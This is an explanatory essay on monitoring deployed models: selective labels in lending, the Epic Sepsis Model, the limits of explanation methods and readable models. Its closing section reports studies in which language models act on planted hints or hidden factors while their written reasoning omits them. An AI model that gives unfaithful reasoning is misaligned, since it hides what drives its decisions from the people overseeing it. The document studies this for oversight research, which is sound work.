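Lenders have long used a workaround called reject inference. In the version that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes, an engineer fits a model to the approved applicants and uses its predictions as stand-in outcomes for the refused ones. This can help with training, but it can't serve as a monitor in the example above. The model is fitted only to people with S, whose behavior hasn't changed, so its predictions will be the same whether 10% or 60% of the refused applicants would repay.

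### Lending to a random few

The lender can get the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. A 1% sample would be 25 people a week. About 15 of them would repay after the change, compared with two or three at release, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Because the sample is random, selection doesn't depend on how trustworthy anyone seems, and every applicant who would otherwise be refused has some chance of a loan, so both assumptions now hold by design.

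Smaller changes take longer to detect. If repayment among refused applicants rose from 10% to 15%, the lender would need about 144 sampled loans, or six weeks' worth, for the rise to be even twice the typical chance variation. It would then have to wait for those loans to mature.

At release, 22 or 23 of the 25 borrowers sampled each week would default. The lender's ordinary approvals produce about 250 defaults a week, so a 1% sample adds 9% to its bad loans. Defaulting also damages the borrowers' credit records. A lender can reduce these defaults by sampling more heavily from applicants just below the cut-off, as long as it records each applicant's chance of selection and gives more weight to those who were less likely to be selected. It will learn nothing about applicants who had no chance of selection.

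Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, discuss withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients, which would amount to a permanent randomized trial. They object that once doctors have built a tool into their routine, withholding its output may put those patients' health at risk.

Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain and compares it with clinicians' guesses on the rest. This evaluation covers more patients, but a model that shares the clinicians' mistakes will score well.

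### Correcting for treatments that worked

Successful treatment can create a feedback loop by making a correct prediction look like a false alarm. The random withholding that Ansari and colleagues discuss would also address this loop, but a hospital can sometimes correct for it by calculation instead.

Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of the 100 would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these patients from deteriorating, so only 30 do. The share of alerts that seem justified (the positive predictive value) is 30%, although the true figure is 50%. Ansari and colleagues recover the true figure by removing the model's effect from the observed outcomes. The model lowered the rate of deterioration by 20 in 1,000, or 0.02, and raised alerts for a tenth of patients, so the corrected value is 0.30 + 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.50.

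It is hard to know that doctors saved 20 patients. The method estimates this from how much the treatment helps the patients who get it and how many more patients get it now than before the hospital began using the model. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by about 65% when the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. But a hospital would have to account for everything that affects both who gets treated and who recovers, and it can't test whether it has.

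Without such a correction, AUC may fall for the good reason described earlier, that doctors have started treating high-risk patients who previously got nothing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that it can also fall for a bad reason. If a hospital used to treat everybody and now treats only the patients a model rates as high-risk, a fall means that low-risk patients are having events, such as heart attacks, that treatment would have prevented. So a team needs a record of the old treatment policy to interpret the new figures.

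### A small group inside a good average

Suppose every outcome arrives on time and unaltered. A lender checks 10,000 decisions and normally finds errors in 10% of them. Then the error rate doubles to 20% in a group that makes up 2% of the cases.

The group has 200 members, so when its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the model makes 40 errors about them instead of 20. Total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,020, and the overall rate from 10% to 10.2%. The standard error of the overall rate, which is the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a rise of 0.2 points. Within the group, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 points. The group's 10-point rise is nearly five times that, which would almost never happen by chance.

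So the same records contain strong evidence of a fault for anyone who knows which 200 cases to look at, but often nobody does. If each record has 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 190 pairs of attributes. Each pair divides people into four groups (yes-yes, yes-no and so on), which makes 760 groups to test. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, an engineer would expect 38 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for an alarm from about 1.6 standard errors to 3.8, which the affected group would still exceed more often than not.

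The search gets harder if more attributes are needed to define the group. Five of the 20 attributes can define 496,128 groups, and testing them all raises the detection threshold to about 5.2 standard errors, so the monitor would probably miss the fault. Allowing any number of attributes gives nearly 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible groups. More outcomes would help, because the evidence grows with the square root of the number of cases, but collecting them takes time. No amount of testing will single out a group if the records omit what sets it apart, and the app users are easy to check only because the lender's software happens to log S.

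### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals usually learn whether a patient had sepsis within days, yet the weaknesses of the Epic Sepsis Model took years to become public. Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, so only about one in eight hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis.

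Part of the disagreement was about what counts as the outcome. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, a definition the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can predict a label accurately even when the label is a poor measure of what people care about. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* describes a well-known case in which an algorithm for allocating extra care measured need by patients' past costs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.

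Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses decision trees fitted to each hospital's own records, and a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
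| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the alarm catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than version 1, but its performance varies a lot between sites. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Staff would also have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

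The labels in this study are selective too. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the study has no record of patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated. Alerts may also prompt doctors to place those orders, which would make some false alarms look like successes. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly when version 2 arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals were already acting on alerts from version 1, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

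The researchers also checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones beyond those expected from the groups' different sepsis rates. That check would not have revealed a fault that affected, say, patients taking a particular drug.

The researchers could not tell from the outcomes alone why version 1 did badly. They suspect several causes, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor, which would have given it access to the doctors' own suspicions. They could identify this possible cause because they knew what went into the model.

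### How often failures go unnoticed

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 19 of 36 public AI incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This figure is easy to misuse.

Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with her every time. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation, which she defines as silent. Excluding that type lowers the silent share from 19 of 36 (53%) to 14 of 31 (45%). Her sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not a machine learning model. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 36% to 69% around the 53% figure.

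The study draws its cases from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press, so they are not a random sample. Those sources leave out failures that nobody notices and failures that a monitor catches within an hour. The study shows that monitors missed many of the failures that became public, but a lender can't use it to estimate what share of its own failures will go undetected.

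Other counts vary with the source of the incidents. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. They note that companies probably fix many problems before anyone outside hears of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Service logs would include many of the crashes and slowdowns that monitors are good at catching.

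Companies also rarely volunteer the information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents alongside companies' securities filings and found that the responsible company had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%.

Even the people affected by a silent failure may struggle to identify it. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, includes a bug that would pass every health check and that users would notice only as a vague, occasional drop in quality. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of failures in one system of language model agents. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, though they stopped 87% from recurring. A person reading the output was the best detector. The paper covers only one system, but it draws on complete failure records, which public databases can't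 provide.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit monitoring duties. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to monitor those systems after release, collect performance data and keep the technical documentation up to date. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths or violations of fundamental rights. Deployers, such as a bank using a credit model it bought, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

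These duties do not yet bind most companies in practice. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including credit scoring, and to August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly delayed the rules without fixing the Act's problems.

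In 77.1% of their incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. However, they searched reports for keywords, and some of the incidents date from as early as 2020, before the Act existed. They also found that incidents detected internally were far more likely to comply with the article (87.5% against 5.3%). That comparison is partly circular, because they judged compliance partly by how an incident was detected.

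In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, used these reports for the first systematic assessment of how the agency oversees AI devices after they reach the market. Such reports depend on someone noticing that a device contributed to harm, which is hard when the device misses a diagnosis that a doctor might also have missed. The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite suggests that routine monitoring by manufacturers is uncommon. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (May 2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, were still urging policymakers to consider requiring it.

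All these rules are mainly about performance and harm. Solozobov adds that neither the EU Act nor SR 11-7, US guidance under which banks should compare their models' outputs with actual outcomes, specifies how to monitor a model while outcomes are missing. A lender could therefore collect performance data for years without looking for S. The EU's data protection law comes closer to requiring reasons, because its safeguards for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects include an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. But these safeguards protect one applicant at a time, and they help only if the explanation identifies what the model actually relied on.

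## What explanations of individual decisions can show

A lender explaining to an applicant why a model refused her loan would usually run a post hoc explanation method, software that examines a finished model and describes one decision at a time. Engineers use the same software to look for shortcuts. Whether they find any depends on the method, the kind of shortcut and what they already suspect.

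### Attributions, concepts and training examples

Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share in the decision. The result is a number for each field of a loan application, or a heat map for an image. Many methods start from the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes as a pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME instead runs the model on many altered versions of one input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs.

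Concept activation methods test for a feature that the user names, such as a hospital tag in an image. The user collects some images that show the tag and others that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations for the two sets. The classifier's weights give the direction in which activations move when a tag is present. The best-known method, TCAV, measures how much a small step in that direction raises the model's score for a given answer.

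Training-point ranking orders training examples by their estimated influence on a decision. The influence of training example i on case t is how much the model's error on t would change if i had counted slightly more in training. The usual estimate is −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i), where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. If the most influential training images for an X-ray all carry a hospital tag, the model may be relying on the tag.

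### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP, a popular attribution package, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the payoff is the gap between the model's output for one applicant and its average output. Let v(T) be the output to expect when only the applicant's values for the features in set T are known. With n features, the credit for feature i is

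φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ].

The sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The result is the same as revealing the applicant's features one at a time, measuring how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

The formula leaves open how to fill in the features that are still hidden. The conditional version takes their values from past cases that match the values revealed so far, while the marginal version takes them from all past cases. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters, using a model with two yes-or-no features.

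Their example fits the month when every salaried applicant came from the app and nobody else did. Suppose half the applicants have both a salary and S, and the other half have neither. The model gives a score of 1 to anyone with a salary and 0 to everyone else, and it ignores S. For an applicant who has both, the expected outputs are:

| What is known about the applicant | Conditional version | Marginal version |
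|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Salary only | 1 | 1 |
| S only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Salary and S | 1 | 1 |

Two orders are possible, so each counts for half. In the conditional version, salary gets ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25 and S also gets 0.25. In the marginal version, salary gets ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and S gets 0. In each version, the two values add up to 0.5, the gap between her score and the average.

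*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the marginal version measures how the prediction would change if someone altered this input and left the others alone, while the conditional version measures how much learning this input's value changes the expected prediction. S gets credit in the conditional version because anyone who learns that an applicant used the app can infer that she has a salary.

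An engineer who wants to know what the model relies on needs the marginal version. The conditional version would give the same 0.25 and 0.25 to a model that used S and ignored salary. The marginal version would give that model different scores, because it runs the model on combinations that never occurred that month, such as a salary without the app. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two versions on a model of loan defaults. Changing the features that the marginal version ranked highest lowered applicants' predicted risk far more than changing those that the conditional version ranked highest.

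Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the conditional version for risk management. They object that the marginal version tests a model on implausible cases and can give very large credits to closely correlated features. The conditional version can also help reveal proxies. If ethnicity gets credit in a lender's model that doesn't use it as an input, the model's inputs must carry information about it. However, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data.

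### A test with planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They planted the shortcuts so that they could score the explanation methods. Their datasets were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

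They then checked that each model had learned its shortcut. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the model did not assign to the altered class, added the shortcut, and measured the share that switched to that class, which they call the spurious score. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. They classified models that scored above 0.85 as spurious, and models that scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut as normal.

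Three measures score how visually similar heat maps are. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and an image that contains the shortcut, and compares the heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious model's heat maps with a normal model's on images without the shortcut. A high score means that someone who inspects only ordinary images gets no warning.
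- The false-alarm measure compares the same two models on images that do contain the shortcut. A high score means that the method tends to flag the shortcut even for a model that ignores it.

These results are for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back from the output to the pixels.

| Measure | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Blur: guided backpropagation |
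|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heat maps located the tag fairly well but not the blur. They also raised false alarms, because normal models' heat maps partly highlighted a tag that the models ignored. Some heat maps may simply respond to sharp edges. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, cites studies in which heat maps barely changed after researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers.

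The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Every method except guided backpropagation scored low, which means the two models' heat maps differed even on ordinary images. But an engineer who has just received a model has no normal model to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert her to a problem.

Concept activation raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it struggled with the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the spurious and normal models looked alike. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments picked out the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

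Training-point ranking could also expose a shortcut, but only if the user chose a test image that contained it. A common quality check for these rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share went up for models that relied on a shortcut, so the check could make a faulty model look better.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance which shortcuts might be present. The table gives the median ratings:

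| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Heat maps and concept scores made the others more cautious, lowering their median rating from 4 for the normal model to 3 for the spurious one. But a 3 is neutral and probably wouldn't stop a release. People who saw training-point ranking rated both models the same.

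Explanations can also lead people to trust a model they should doubt. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail, such as the model's 93.7% accuracy. Predicting that everyone passes would have been more accurate, at 94.8%. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and nobody fully worked out how it made its predictions. The researchers deliberately left out feature attributions, so the study shows the effect of irrelevant detail but doesn't test attribution methods.

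### Shortcuts that explanations did reveal

Other experiments had better results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers chose the photographs so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then showed the classifier's predictions for ten new photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

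The same paper reports an experiment with two text classifiers that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One had learned from features such as author names and scored 94.0% on held-out messages, the usual test, against 88.6% for a cleaned-up version. On websites about the same topics, it scored 57.3%, against 69.0%. The researchers recruited people online who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. By comparing the words each classifier relied on, most of them picked the cleaned-up version, although the other had scored higher on the held-out messages.

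The researchers planted the snow shortcut, but explanations have also exposed shortcuts nobody knew about. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated cues. The paper examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. Heat maps of the classifier's decisions highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

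Inspecting heat maps one by one did not reveal a shortcut in another of the team's models. The team then used SpRAy, a method that groups heat maps by similarity so that a person can check a few from each group. One group of aeroplane images showed that the model was using the padding software had added at the borders to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the model's output.

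Later work has extended this approach and found some of its limits. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, searched for sounds that recur across explanations and found a model that used laughter to detect applause. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds statistical tests over whole datasets, because most earlier analyses examined one image at a time. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy on datasets of 1,000 images in which few cases contradicted the shortcut, and some groups had only eight training images. SpRAy performed poorly with this imbalance and with complex shortcuts, such as using a person's gender to predict blond hair.

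In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, objecting that the three measures are hard to interpret. In their tests with simple shapes, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, nearly as high as the 1.000 scored by ideal heat maps.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to judge the explanations. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type, then tested whether it could tell from the remaining models' explanations which ones relied on the shortcut. Guessing would be right half the time. Using heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and almost always on another. It often succeeded even on images that contained no shortcut,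 where a person would have nothing obvious to notice.

These results are compatible because the searches started from different information. The students saw snow in the photographs, and nearly half had thought of it before they saw any explanation. The horse classifier's heat maps were of images that contained the tag, a small object that looked out of place once someone noticed it. Background blur has no such outline. The classifier in the rebuttal had 70 examples of models with the shortcut it was meant to detect. An engineer with one model and an unknown fault doesn't have those examples. That experiment shows that explanations contain traces of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that people can find them.

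Much recent work still starts with a problem that the user already suspects. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses sensitive attributes that the user already knows. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a decision to parts of influential training images. The method located a planted patch, but the researchers ran it on test images that contained the patch.

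### Why a credit is a poor guide to reliance

In a loan application, S appears by name in the list of credits, so an engineer could notice it even if they hadn't suspected it. But S can have zero credit even when the decision depends on it.

Suppose a lender scores applicants as J × S − 0.5 × S and approves anyone above zero. J is +1 for salaried applicants and −1 for the self-employed, S is +1 for app users and −1 for others, and all four combinations are equally common. A salaried app user scores 0.5 and gets the loan. If she didn't use the app, she would score −0.5 and the lender would refuse her. Yet her Shapley credit for S is zero, because it averages the effect of revealing S before J, which lowers her expected score by 0.5, and after J, which raises it by 0.5.

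*Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that a zero Shapley value does not imply zero contribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds Shapley values conceptually limited for any model whose features' effects do not simply add up.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature formulas, each feature gets the credit it would get if its formula were the whole model.

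The idea behind the proof works even with one feature. Suppose low, medium and high incomes are equally common, and three models score them as follows:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Credit for a medium income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 20 | +10 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 60 | +10 |

The average score in each model is 50, so an applicant with a medium income gets a credit of +10 from all three. A high income would raise her score by 10 points in model A, lower it by 40 in model B and make no difference in model C. The credit compares her with the average applicant, so she can't use it to predict how her score would change if her income changed.

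The theorem applies to a user who sees only the credits and must decide which of two descriptions fits the model's behaviour near a given case, for example that it ignores a feature or that it responds to it. Specificity is the chance of recognising a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising one that responds to it, each for the model that is hardest to recognise. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. The theorem shows that the total can't exceed 1, so no way of reading the credits is guaranteed to beat guessing.

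The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously, that the comparison data include some values further away, and that the model's output can vary freely outside the neighbourhood of the case. Moderately sized neural networks meet the last condition. But the theorem is about the worst case, and trained models might be easier to interpret.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the credit that explanation methods assigned to a feature to judge whether raising the feature would raise the network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

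They recommend changing the feature directly and running the model again, as the engineer could have done with salary and S. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs can detect a 1% response to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together, and the engineer still has to choose which features to vary.

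Real cases can help show whether a model relies on a suspected pattern. Before editing any texts, *UNMASK* looks at training examples that contain the pattern but whose label is the opposite of the one it suggests. A model that relies on the pattern will still predict the suggested label unusually often. The lender could likewise check whether, among defaulters, the model approved app users more often than others.

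In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) trace uninformative explanations to the models being explained. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that would give an applicant the score they received. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could treat other applicants. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for shallow ones. Seeing explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't remove the problem. They conjecture that explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tables of data.

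### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019) argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. The best-known example of such a model, described in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015), predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see on a graph what each one contributes. The graphs showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

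Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Suppose 15% of them would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, compared with 10% of everyone else. A model fitted to the records would rate their risk of death as half that of other patients. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send home the people who most needed treatment.

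Held-out records would have contained the same pattern, so testing on them would not have exposed the danger, and monitoring outcomes would have revealed it only after patients had died. A doctor who reads the asthma term can see the problem before release, and an engineer can then correct that term by hand without changing the rest of the model.

In the 1990s, an earlier project found the same pattern in a set of readable rules. Its researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they chose not to use it on patients. The network had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

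A readable model therefore helps reveal unknown shortcuts, which most participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues missed. If the loan model is a short sum, a reader only has to recognise that S doesn't belong on the list of weights. She still needs some knowledge of lending, just as the doctors needed to know that asthma is dangerous.

Correlated features make such a list harder to interpret. If salary and S always coincide in the old records, a score of 5 × salary − 4 × S gives every past applicant the same result as 1 × salary. A reader might think the lender had been penalising app users, although the S term had never affected any decision on its own. The term would start to matter when someone with a salary applied from outside the app and scored 5 instead of 1. Proxies also make the list harder to interpret. A pneumonia model without the asthma field could learn the same pattern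 from inhaler prescriptions. Similarly, a reader who sees the rounding of incomes on the loan model's list may not know that it is a proxy for S.

Even a short list can be hard to check. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to spot a simple house-price model's mistakes, even though they could see its weights.

*Why Should I Trust You?* raises another objection, that readable models can be less flexible, accurate or efficient. On the pneumonia data, however, the readable model did about as well as the complex ones. Rudin argues that this is common for tables with meaningful fields. Many models often fit such data equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is readable. A lender can check by fitting both kinds and comparing them on held-out records, but this test may overstate the complex model's accuracy if its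 advantage comes from shortcuts, as it did for the text classifier that used author names.

The objection is much stronger for language. *Why Should I Trust You?* points out that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Nobody has built a model that can write software or hold a conversation and is simple enough to read. A lender can replace an opaque credit model with a readable one, but people have to rely on other evidence for a language model, starting with the reasons the model writes down.

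## What a language model's written reasoning leaves out

Before answering, many recent language models write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as helpful for solving difficult problems and useful to safety researchers, who can read how a model seems to have reached its answer.

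Suppose the lender uses a language model to decide loan applications. In its written reasoning on one application, the model adds up the applicant's debts, calculates that repayments would take 45% of her income, and concludes that this is too high. It refuses the loan. A loan officer who checks the sum may well agree. The reasoning is then plausible, meaning it would be a good reason for the decision. It is faithful only if it reflects what actually led the model to refuse. If the model would have approved the same application with a note saying it came through the partner's app, the reasoning has left out something the decision depended on.

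The officer can judge plausibility from the transcript alone. Faithfulness also depends on what the model would have decided if the application had been different, and one transcript can't show that.

We have little reason to expect a chain of thought to be complete. A model's answer depends on activations computed from its whole context, and the model puts only some of the information in them into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Reasoning can help a model get the right answer without listing everything that influenced that answer.

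### Planted hints

The most direct test of faithfulness is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. They asked a model a question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
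3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

The models often used a hint without mentioning it.

A strong hint lets researchers judge individual cases. Suppose a model answers C to 5 of 100 questions without the hint and to 65 with it. If the hint never steers the model away from C, the model would have given at most 5 of those 65 answers anyway. About 92% of the C answers therefore depend on the hint, and a chain of thought that reaches C without mentioning it is almost certainly unfaithful.

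But the lender has to find influences that nobody planted, and these may be much weaker.

### A search for biases that the reasoning doesn't cite

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated such a search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model doesn't cite it as a justification. A bias in this sense need not be unfair.

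Their definition compares two versions of each input, one with the factor added or strengthened and the other with it removed or weakened. Most pairs get the same decision. A pair whose decision flips is called discordant. The factor is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- **Influence.** Significantly more pairs flip in one direction than in the other.
- **Silence.** The model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the discordant pairs.

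A model counts as citing a factor if it uses that factor as a justification or dismisses it as irrelevant. Simply repeating a detail from the application doesn't count.

The search needs only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. It works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Software sorts the task's inputs into 10 groups by similarity and picks three from each.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads these 30 inputs, without the tested model's responses, and lists factors that might affect a decision.
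3. **Edit.** For each factor, it writes instructions for adding and removing it, and software uses these to make the paired versions. Another model checks the edits and discards factors whose edits also change something else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
4. **Screen.** The tested model decides on the original inputs. Factors that it cites in more than 30% of its answers drop out, since they are not hidden.
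5. **Test.** The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs, then on more, with the number drawn from each group doubling at each stage. A factor drops out if the model cites it in too many discordant pairs, or if it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

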